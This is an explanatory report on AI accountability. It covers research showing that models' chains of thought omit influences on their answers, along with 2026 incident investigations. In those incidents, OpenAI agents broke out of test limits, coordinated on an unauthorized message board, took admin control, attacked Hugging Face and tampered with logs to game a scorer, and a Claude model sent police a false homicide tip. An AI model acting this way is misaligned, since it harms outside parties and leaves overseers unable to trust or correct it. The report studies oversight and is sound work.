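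The model's own explanation can help with that. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and collected an explanation with each answer. They then changed one or two details of the case. Five other models tried to predict the new answer, once without the explanation and once with it. If A is the share of correct predictions, the measure of how much the explanations helped is

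(A with explanation − A without) / (1 − A without)

If explanations raise predictors' accuracy from 80 to 84 per cent, they have provided 4 of a possible 20 points, a score of 20 per cent. The 18 models scored between 11 and 37 per cent. Explanations written by other models helped less, even when those models were stronger, which suggests that a model has some information about itself that an outside observer lacks.

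But between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on and explained that it would avoid active measures when the numbers of deaths were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so anyone who had relied on its explanation would have predicted the wrong choice.

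Mayne and colleagues collected only one answer to each version of a question, so some of these contradictions may be ordinary variation between runs. For this reason, *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects to treating single runs as definitive evidence of faithfulness. Chance seems a less likely explanation for the car dilemma, because Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question. Larkfield's investigator should use the model's explanation to choose which experiments to run, and believe it only if the results support it.

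### Explanations from outside and inside the model

Researchers developed methods for explaining models' decisions before language models could generate their own explanations. Two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, estimate how much each feature contributed to one decision by making many small changes to the input and observing the outputs. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how a dishonest developer could defeat them. The altered inputs often look unlike real cases, so the researchers built a classifier that discriminated by race on real people's data but followed a harmless rule when an input looked artificial. The two methods mostly detected the harmless rule, so their explanations could hide the discrimination. *SHLIME* (2025) is an attempt to make such methods harder to fool.

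The same problem can arise with language models without any dishonesty. A model that recognises an altered file as a test may not respond as it did in October. The investigator should make sure the file still looks ordinary without page 212, for example by renumbering the pages.

Interpretability researchers try to avoid the problem by examining a model's internal activity. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, did this with a model that looked for security flaws in code. They trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. The probes could usually detect whether the model's reasoning included a particular step, such as identifying a flaw, but classifiers that used only the text of the reasoning did about as well. A probe can establish that information was present inside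 a model during a decision, but not that the model used it.

To test whether the model used the pattern of activity that one probe had found, the researchers suppressed it. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed patterns chosen at random. This is some evidence that the pattern influenced the verdicts, but it is weaker evidence about any single decision, because suppressing random patterns also changed verdicts.

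In another experiment, Li and colleagues gave models hints attributed to an authority, much like the chief executive's e-mail. The hints changed some answers, but seven kinds of internal analysis did not isolate a compact mechanism behind the changes. The methods may have missed one, or the influence may have been spread through the whole model. At present, the investigator would learn more about the e-mail's influence by deleting it and running the model again than by searching for its effects inside the model. A bank that rents a model from another company usually could not search inside it anyway.

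### What a chain of thought leaves out

A model's chain of thought may leave out something that changed its answer, even though it is written before the answer and so seems to be better evidence than an explanation composed later. Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* measured how often the chain of thought acknowledged such an influence. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the researchers added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions, such as an answer the user seemed to favour or a clue in the metadata. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in its chain of thought 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time.

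The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a chain's length and apparent care don't show that it is complete. When training had rewarded models for exploiting hints, their chains mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

Young tested the same kinds of hint on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for the worst model to 89.9 per cent for the best. It was 53.9 per cent for hints that invited the model to agree with somebody, the kind most like the chief executive's e-mail. These figures are approximate, because three ways of classifying the same answers gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

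Measured rates of acknowledgement are still useful to an investigator who finds no mention of the e-mail in the model's chain of thought. Suppose the investigator initially put the chance that the e-mail changed the recommendation at 50 per cent. If the model acknowledges such influences 25 per cent of the time, the omission lowers that chance only to 43 per cent. If the rate is 54 per cent, the chance falls to 32 per cent, and if it is 90 per cent, to 9 per cent. The omission therefore means little until somebody has measured how often that particular model acknowledges such influences. A chain of thought that cited the e-mail as a reason to approve would have been much stronger evidence.

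Young also searched for keywords and found that about 87.5 per cent of the chains acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. An organisation that stored only the answers would have lost most of the evidence.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that chains of thought can also be unfaithful on ordinary questions, without artificial planted hints. One sign was that a model gave the same answer to two contradictory questions, with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length were unfaithful less often, but the problem remained.

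Researchers at Google DeepMind argue in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that critics have drawn too strong a conclusion from such results. They say that chains of thought are mostly unfaithful on easy tasks, which the model could answer without one, but should be informative on hard tasks, where the model needs the chain to reach the right answer. This seems right, and it suggests which parts of the October chain to trust. The model probably had to write out its comparison of test results from different parts of a 300-page file, but the chief executive's opinion could have influenced it without appearing in the chain.

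### Newer models write less down

The argument from necessity weakens as models learn to do more without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports estimates by the UK's AI Security Institute that, with no chain of thought, GPT-5.6 Sol can solve 3.6-minute mathematics problems half the time and GPT-6 Astra can do the same with 30.9-minute problems. The institute warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training.

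OpenAI found that Astra's chains were shorter, less informative and more often empty than its predecessor's. In one test, researchers added a patient's opinion to health questions. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the chain gave reasons that appeared independent of it. Astra's final answers mentioned the influence more often than the older model's did. Young found the reverse with other models, which is a good reason to keep both the chain and the final answer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that auditors will need methods beyond examining the chain of thought.

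Other developers report milder problems. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) compares what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models but still legible. Anthropic's tests kept finding some unfaithful reasoning, though less in its more powerful models. Each company measures faithfulness differently, so readers cannot rank the companies from these disclosures.

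A model's chain of thought can also mislead in several ways, which require different tests. Davies and Bearman distinguish a justification written after the model has settled on an answer, text that helps the model calculate but does not describe the calculation, and reasoning hidden in the choice of words. Researchers can expose an invented justification by planting hints. To detect the other two problems, they delete or damage parts of the chain, or rephrase it, and see whether the model's performance drops.

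Reviewers may also be unable to understand the model's recorded reasoning or get access to it. The AI Security Institute found Astra's compressed style generally understandable, but in another report OpenAI published plain-language translations beside some of its agents' reasoning. Customers often see only a summary, which Li and colleagues warn may omit the model's hesitations and corrections. In the institute's long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80 per cent of the summaries were missing. Larkfield can keep the original text because it runs its own model, but a hospital would have to negotiate access before signing a contract.

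### Reasons that people invent

Human reviewers may not know their own reasons either. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. In one experiment, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the rightmost pair. They said they had chosen it for its quality and denied that its position had mattered.

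Critics replied that people do know some of the causes of their behaviour, and that it would be more useful to study when they do. Still, the evidence that people invent reasons has grown. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006), experimenters secretly swapped the option a person had chosen for the one they had rejected. Many people did not notice and gave reasons for a choice they had never made. The researchers found very few differences between these reasons and the ones people gave for their real choices.

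One of Larkfield's reviewers could therefore have approved the extension because of the chief executive's e-mail while sincerely giving the monitoring as the reason. One can fairly ask why a model should face a stricter standard than that reviewer. If people could rely only on advice whose true causes they knew, Larkfield would have to dismiss its human advisers too. An accountability body can often judge a decision without knowing its true causes, as a court can when it reviews an official's decision.

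People are accountable for the reasons they give, even when they are wrong about what caused their decisions. Larkfield's directors can question a reviewer who signed a statement of reasons, expect the same reasoning in the next case, and replace a reviewer whose reasons repeatedly don't match the evidence. A model bears no consequences, and its next version may decide on a completely different basis.

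A model's mistake can also affect more files than a reviewer's. A reviewer who reads 200 of a company's 500 files in a year can affect only those 200 by deferring to the chief executive. A model that reads every file and has the same fault can affect all 500, as well as files at other companies that use it.

Models are also much easier to test than people. Larkfield can run its model 100 times without page 212, but it can't make a human reviewer forget that page and vote again. It makes sense to require this test of the model alone, because the test takes little effort and the fault could be widespread. For both people and models, the company can require that someone else be able to check their reasons against the evidence.

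### What a review body can do

Keeping old versions of a model is the easiest remedy for a company that runs its own. A model with a trillion parameters takes up two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits on an ordinary disk drive. The copies need good security, because a thief could use them. A customer that rents a model depends on the supplier to keep the old version available. It should also keep its own prompts and outputs. Users of Claude Fable 5 had to let Anthropic retain their prompts and outputs for 30 days, but that would not help an investigator who started three months later.

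Larkfield could experiment on an archived model after an accident, but it would gain more by running the experiments before the vote. It could run the model on each important file 20 times with executives' messages included and 20 times without them. If the recommendation changed, the members would know that the advice was not independent of their superiors. These runs can reveal only influences that somebody thought to remove. Larkfield could prevent this particular influence more simply by leaving executives' opinions out of the model's copy of the file.

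For some high-stakes decisions, an organisation can use a model simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose a bank gives loan applicants three points for each missed payment and one for each €1,000 of debt, and refuses anyone with more than 10. An applicant with two missed payments and €6,000 of debt has 12 points. Anyone can repeat the sum to see why the bank refused the loan and that one fewer missed payment would have brought the total down to 9, though the bank would still have to justify its choice of points.

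Such a model suits credit decisions much better than a 300-page safety file, because somebody would first have to turn the file into numbers. The judgement that most needed checking would have been made at that step, before anyone used the formula. The summary of Tern's first tests would have become "4 tasks solved", and the formula would have had no place for the one-hour limit.

Larkfield can also refuse to rely on anything in a recommendation that its members cannot check. If the model cites page 140 for its claim that the testers stopped after an hour, a reviewer can read that page, and how the model noticed the time limit hardly matters. A reviewer cannot check a statement that the risks seem acceptable overall in the same way, because it cites no specific evidence.

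Applying this rule to everything would waste useful advice. A model might flag most defective proposals without being able to explain every flag. Its unexplained warnings are worth following up, since a false one only adds some reading time, but reviewers should not read less because the model approved a proposal without explanation.

People have to do at least some of the checking. Li and colleagues gave a jury of three OpenAI models the code, another model's reasoning and answer, and the correct answer. Human reviewers had judged 34 analyses incorrect, and the jury agreed on only four. In one case, all three models accepted an explanation of a memory error that could not happen as described.

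A reviewer who checks only the pages a model cites, however carefully, cannot see what the model left out. In October, a reviewer could have confirmed every claim about the monitoring in the recommendation without reading page 212. At least one member should therefore read the original test results and a random selection of other pages before seeing the model's recommendation.

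## What two incident investigations in 2026 could establish

Larkfield's investigator starts with a known attack and works backwards, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic first had to discover that their AI agents had acted outside their permitted limits, mostly during tests. Both companies had detailed logs of what the agents did. But somebody needed a reason to read them, and those records could not show why employees had let a test continue.

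### What OpenAI's staff knew before the intrusion

OpenAI's August technical report on the Hugging Face incident gives a rough timeline of who knew what. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board that agents had set up without permission, as well as forbidden internet use. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using a message board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

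On 5 July another alarm led responders to evidence that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, preserved its storage and restricted access, then resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. During this response, the leaders in charge of detecting and handling incidents did not know about the message board or how much the agents' messages mattered. Their colleagues had come across such messages nearly six weeks earlier and again eight days earlier.

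The clean-up also seems to have cleared the messages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) has a section headed "Message board is wiped and rebuilt", and agents started a new board on 8 July. The old messages may survive in the storage OpenAI preserved, but staff looking at the working system on 7 July presumably could no longer have seen them.

Over the next few days, the agents broke into Hugging Face, which disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July, after investigating another alarm.

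Some of OpenAI's monitoring was not running on the model responsible, but other alarms went off and people responded to them. In November OpenAI said it now monitored most uses of its models, including all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. That should reveal more incidents, but it would not have helped on 27 June, when the tool worked and the test continued anyway. OpenAI's plan to centralise its incident response addresses that problem more directly.

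How OpenAI classified the events may have contributed. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the incident "primarily as a security issue" and only later as a case of models using misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Security staff close the holes they find, and OpenAI's closed this one within two days. Specialists in model behaviour might have asked why the agents tried to get out, and whether they would look for another hole. OpenAI was describing the later intrusion, so it is only a guess that staff saw the events of 5 July the same way.

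Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues are much harsher in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (2026). They count 64 days between the first warning and the day OpenAI found a last version of the model still running. They argue that talk of rogue agents distracts investigators from what managers decided. A good example is the decision to resume testing on 7 July, which people made two days after finding that agents had taken control of an internal service.

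But they also write that OpenAI ignored the warning signs in May, which goes further than the published evidence supports. The team may have told a manager who did nothing, assumed that somebody else would report the signs, or judged them harmless. OpenAI concedes only that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

Outsiders know almost nothing about how the Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review. OpenAI writes in its account of the initial response that teams reported regularly to executive leadership and that outside lawyers and experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped, but it does not mention the committee there. The directors may have questioned executives closely in private or received a summary afterwards. If nobody above the executives supervised the review, the executives were overseeing an inquiry into decisions made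 under their own authority, perhaps including some they made themselves.

### Three outsiders and one week of events

OpenAI also invited in two employees of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises, over three visits in July and August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they were allowed to do.

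OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts the investigators read were from 7 July or later. The seven agreed questions concerned the models: which ones took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid anything or worked together, and whether the nature of the test had contributed. The scope excluded the warnings in May, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

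The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not try to confirm it. The account of what employees knew in May, June and early July therefore rests mainly on OpenAI's word. The claim that leaders did not know about the message board deserves checking, even though the account is embarrassing for the company, because they would look worse if they had known and carried on.

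OpenAI could also redact anything non-public except the broad scope and terms of the work. METR states at the top of its report that, apart from the redactions it notes, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". This assurance is valuable because readers would otherwise have to wonder about every missing detail, but it applies only to what the investigators saw. It would not cover an e-mail from 27 June that they never asked for.

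Critics object that an inquiry is hardly independent if the company under investigation can edit the report and refuse access next time. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also admits that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators, and that this concern "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions, but its position resembles that of a reviewer at Larkfield who will need the head of product's goodwill next year.

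The investigation nonetheless produced findings that were embarrassing for OpenAI. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. Many recognised that they were going beyond their task and carried on. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at finding out how the automated scorer would mark them.

That explanation comes partly from the agents' chains of thought, which can omit influences on a model's behaviour. The messages are somewhat better evidence of the agents' plans, because the agents relied on them to coordinate. METR also found a cause that people had introduced unintentionally. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and the test's makers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs cannot be broken into in the required way.

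The investigators guarded unusually well against the risk that the party under review would choose the evidence. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out the limits of this selection, and before their last visit ended they had another 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. They then drew 100 messages at random, tried to find the transcript in which an agent had written each one, and estimated from the results that they had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. Larkfield's auditor would be making a similar check by comparing the log of tests with the computing bill, although in this investigation OpenAI had supplied both sets of records.

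The investigators found that agents had tampered with the record of their own actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, though only in small and fairly obvious experiments. Agents also had administrator access to the system that held the message board by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board. METR thinks it unlikely that agents changed the messages in any way that mattered, because it saw only failed attempts, but it cannot rule this out. If OpenAI had sent a daily hash of the board to an outside party, the investigators could have checked whether anyone had altered the older messages.

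Three people had six days to review more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Those copies overlooked a large amount of data for an early chart and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. METR could not rule out that the copies had lied. A model from another company would have been less likely to share the attackers' faults, but using one would have required OpenAI to show its own models' unedited reasoning to a competitor's model.

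OpenAI's report covers a longer period but gives less insight into anyone's thinking. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that it quotes essentially no reasoning by the models and none by employees. METR supplied the models' reasoning, including why an agent joined the attack, though partly in paraphrase because OpenAI limited it to 30 direct quotations. Nobody has supplied the employees' reasoning, so readers cannot learn why the on-call staff let the test run on 27 June.

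### Hugging Face's own records

The best check on OpenAI's logs came from Hugging Face, the company its agents had attacked. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Hugging Face also reported that its investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same account at the outside service.

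The first match could have been a coincidence, since stolen credentials can pass through many hands, but the server name and the shared account made that much less likely. The two companies had kept their records separately and for different purposes, and neither could have arranged for them to agree. We know about these matches from OpenAI, but it had no obvious reason to invent evidence against itself.

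Hugging Face's records also helped establish when the attack ended. The company reports that it cut off the intruders on 13 July, and the transcripts METR examined show the agents losing access at that point. METR could therefore check the end date OpenAI had chosen for the investigation against another company's account.

OpenAI would probably have contacted Hugging Face about the credentials even without a public disclosure. Hugging Face could give such a useful answer because it had already investigated. If Hugging Face had deleted its logs or never noticed the intrusion, OpenAI would have had only records from systems that its own agents had tampered with. Hugging Face still cannot help with the earlier part of the timeline, because its servers have no record of what anyone at OpenAI thought on 27 June.

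### The false police tip

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described several cases in which Claude models did things they should not have. In one, on 18 July, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

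Nearly all of the delay came before Anthropic found the tip. It found the tip on 28 September, after 72 days, and notified the police on 7 October, nine days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. Anthropic says it notified them on 8 October, as soon as its technical review was complete. Both dates may be right, because Bot Mutiny cites a TechCrunch report that the company notified the police on the 7th and met them on the 8th. Nine days is not long for a careful review, but Anthropic might have done better to warn the police before finishing it, because they could have started looking for the tip as soon as they had its date.

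Anthropic and the police both had good records of the false tip, but nobody at either organisation knew about it for more than two months. Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the submission in their website's records after hearing from the company. The website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. The spam filter kept a false lead from reaching detectives, but it also removed the most likely way for someone outside Anthropic to notice the tip.

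It is less clear why Anthropic looked in September, and neither Fortune nor Bot Mutiny explains it. Anthropic presents the October report as part of an effort to publish more often about its models' behaviour. It had also spent much of the summer searching old transcripts for more serious incidents, so the September search may have grown out of that work.

The summer searches show that a company can easily miss incidents in its own logs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases in which Claude had entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. The company had used an AI agent to help pick out the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed some. Anthropic noticed this only in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, and then found a fourth case, from January.

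It next scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. This larger search found the four known cases again and no others of similar or worse severity.

The four known cases worked rather like seeded cases. If the search could detect only half of all such incidents, it would have had a 6 per cent chance (0.5^4) of finding all four. If it could detect 80 per cent, the chance would have been 41 per cent. Finding all four is therefore good evidence that the search worked to some extent, but it could easily have missed one incident in five. All four cases also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so the search may do much worse with a different kind of incident, such as a false police tip.

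Anthropic published the results of that search on 9 September, 19 days before it found the tip. Either the transcript was not among the 481 million, or the search missed it, perhaps because sending a form looked harmless compared with a break-in. Anthropic had also run automated monitors over recent tests, but *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes them as looking for escapes from test environments and faults in the set-up, in tests of unreleased models. Claude Haiku 4.5, which sent the tip, was already on sale. Anthropic had also given it tasks on ordinary web pages, so a monitor looking for escapes might not have flagged anything. The monitors' limited scope seems the most likely reason for the delay, but this is an inference from what they covered.

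The police could confirm their own case because Anthropic told them about it. Its October report named none of the organisations involved, for good reasons: some of the motive was their own request, and some was to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Anthropic says it notified each government agency, and those agencies can compare its account with their own logs. Outsiders, however, have to accept Anthropic's judgement that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

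### Failures shown and failures suspected

| | Known at the time | Recovered later | Still unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings at OpenAI, May to early July | Some staff had seen the agents' messages | The dates of the alarms and responses, from OpenAI's account | Whom the May team told, and why tests continued |
| Intrusion at Hugging Face | Hugging Face knew that it had an intruder | The link to OpenAI, and most of the agents' messages | Whether agents altered some records, and what the committee did |
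| False police tip | Nobody knew | The date, the text and the model responsible | What prompted the search, and why earlier ones did not find the tip |

There is strong evidence that information failed to reach the people at OpenAI who needed it. By the company's own account, staff had seen the message board before 5 July, but the leaders of the response did not know about it. That weakness would have mattered even if the agents had left Hugging Face alone. Anthropic's monitoring also clearly failed to catch the false tip, since the company had the record for 72 days.

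Diffusion of responsibility is a plausible explanation for the silence at OpenAI. Several groups each dealt with one part of the problem, and each could have assumed that another was looking at the whole. But the published accounts contain no evidence that anyone did assume this. The May team could instead have written a clear warning that a busy manager never opened, in which case OpenAI should ask whether that manager had too many warnings to read.

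The advice of 27 June could be a case of routine approval. To find out, an investigator would need to know how many alarms the on-call staff had handled that month, how many tests they had stopped, and whether they had the authority to stop this one. If the staff examined the activity carefully and concluded that it could not spread, their advice was an honest error.

There is even less evidence of capture. OpenAI had reasons to want the tests finished, and it later dismissed three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes, but neither fact shows that anyone influenced the decisions of 27 June or 7 July.

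Somebody at Anthropic also had to decide what the model could do on strangers' websites. According to Bot Mutiny, the instructions forbade it to enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but Anthropic acknowledges that they "did not rule out form submissions". A reviewer might have caught that gap before the test began, but it is unclear whether a reviewer missed it or nobody reviewed the instructions.

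The US Federal Trade Commission, a Senate subcommittee and several state attorneys general are investigating the Hugging Face incident, as Stephanie Nguyen and colleagues note. They are better placed than METR was to ask about people, because they can demand internal messages and question employees under oath. If the staff who let the tests continue wrote down their reasons at the time, investigators can compare those reasons with what the staff had seen. Otherwise, investigators will have to rely on what people remember months later, when they are questioned with lawyers present.

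## Outside auditors and staff disclosures as checks on internal review

An outside auditor could have asked Larkfield's testers about the one-hour limit without worrying about next year's promotions. An auditor who had visited four other labs, and knew that three of them allow a full day for each task, would probably have asked on the first morning. Customers also have better reason to trust an approval from someone who would have lost nothing by refusing it.

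Much of this advantage disappears if Larkfield chooses the auditor, pays the bill and decides which files to hand over. The auditor then has many of the same reasons for leniency as the review group. Employees who talk to outsiders can reveal some of what an auditor never sees, but they may lose their jobs for it.

### Auditors who need the client

Some of the best evidence on outside auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions for the regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment with this system. Some plants, picked at random, kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the rest, the experimenters assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had others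 repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also tied the auditors' pay to accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Auditors under the new rules reported more truthfully, and the plants they visited then polluted less. The experimenters changed several rules at once, so the results can't show how much each change contributed. Smoke is also easier to measure than the quality of an AI company's safeguards. Two competent evaluators may disagree about whether Tern is safe without either being dishonest.

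The incentives, though, transfer easily. Suppose that keeping Larkfield as a client is worth 5 in future profit, and that an unfavourable report cuts the auditor's chance of keeping it from 90 to 50 per cent. Honesty then costs the auditor 0.4 × 5, or 2, in expected profit. If exposure as too lenient would cost 20, leniency is more profitable whenever the chance of exposure is below 10 per cent. Having a second team repeat one audit in five would raise the expected loss from leniency to 4, provided that team always detected it. If auditors were instead assigned at random, so that their reports couldn't win or lose them the client, they would give up nothing by being honest.

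Companies choose and pay their financial auditors too. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned more from consulting and other services for the energy company Enron than from auditing its accounts, which turned out to be badly misleading.

Auditors can also become lenient when no money is at stake. In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that evaluators work inside AI companies, with about as much access as the companies' own risk teams. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026), Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, says auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. But he also thinks auditors who have a desk in the building and join the staff for Friday drinks will struggle to criticise people who have become almost their friends.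 Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor who directs a consultancy, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

Both worries seem justified. An audit firm could split the work much as a company can with its own reviewers. Some auditors would sit with the engineers, and others who have never met the engineers would write the verdict.

An auditor who tested Tern from a Larkfield staff account might see slightly better behaviour than a customer would. Krywko also reports an experiment by Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, in which models tended to answer more cautiously when they appeared to be talking to employees of AI labs, though the effects were small on average.

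Accountants have detailed standards for what counts as revenue, but it is less clear what an AI auditor should compare a company with. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and companies don't make claims precise enough for anyone to verify. Cotra works at METR, which does this kind of evaluation, so her argument doesn't promote her employer's business. The objection applies less to simpler questions, such as whether Larkfield's monitoring ran on the first day, which an auditor can answer without knowing how to measure the risk of losing control of a model.

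### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI (listed as SpaceX in later announcements). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and have an internal team check that this monitoring works. It should also hire an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the controls, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole arrangement and make sure problems get fixed.

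The commitments are voluntary and create no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called them "morally binding". According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", and David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

The accord had no dates. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the White House published dates on 3 December, after its AI task force met with the companies.

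| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a dated plan for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Bring minimum internal standards for the controls into effect |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of directors to check compliance |

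The order of these steps is a little odd, because a company may hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards to audit, and its directors may meet to review compliance with those standards on the day they take effect. The companies have promised only to aim to hold that meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could sign a contract on 31 December and keep its promise without receiving a report in 2027.

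Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also does not define who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could therefore help design a company's controls and then certify them, or agree to a scope so narrow that it leaves out the main risk. The gap is real, although Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from rules that favoured accredited firms.

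Even a good auditor may have little effect if nobody has to act on the findings. Miranda Bogen, who directs the governance lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, made this point to Rubio-Licht (2026) in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. She wants measurement standards, mandatory fixes for defects and a clear division of responsibilities, so that evaluation does not become "a checkbox exercise". Under the accord, the findings go to a committee of directors, and if the directors do nothing, the public may never learn that action was needed.

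If the auditor and the directors both rely on the internal team's summary, they can also repeat the team's mistakes, just as Larkfield's five reviewers could share one another's. The auditor should at least read the original test results.

Still, the dates are useful because on 1 January a journalist can ask each of the six companies to name its auditor, and a refusal would be informative. Journalists had nothing so definite to ask about before December.

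### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is one of the most thorough outside examinations of a frontier lab. METR investigated how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Faster research leaves review bodies less time between models, and Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI plausibly explains the change.

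METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees to the question for 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

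METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the result may not extend to messier work.

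METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, so readers can't check it. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that might help other developers move faster. The redactions included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

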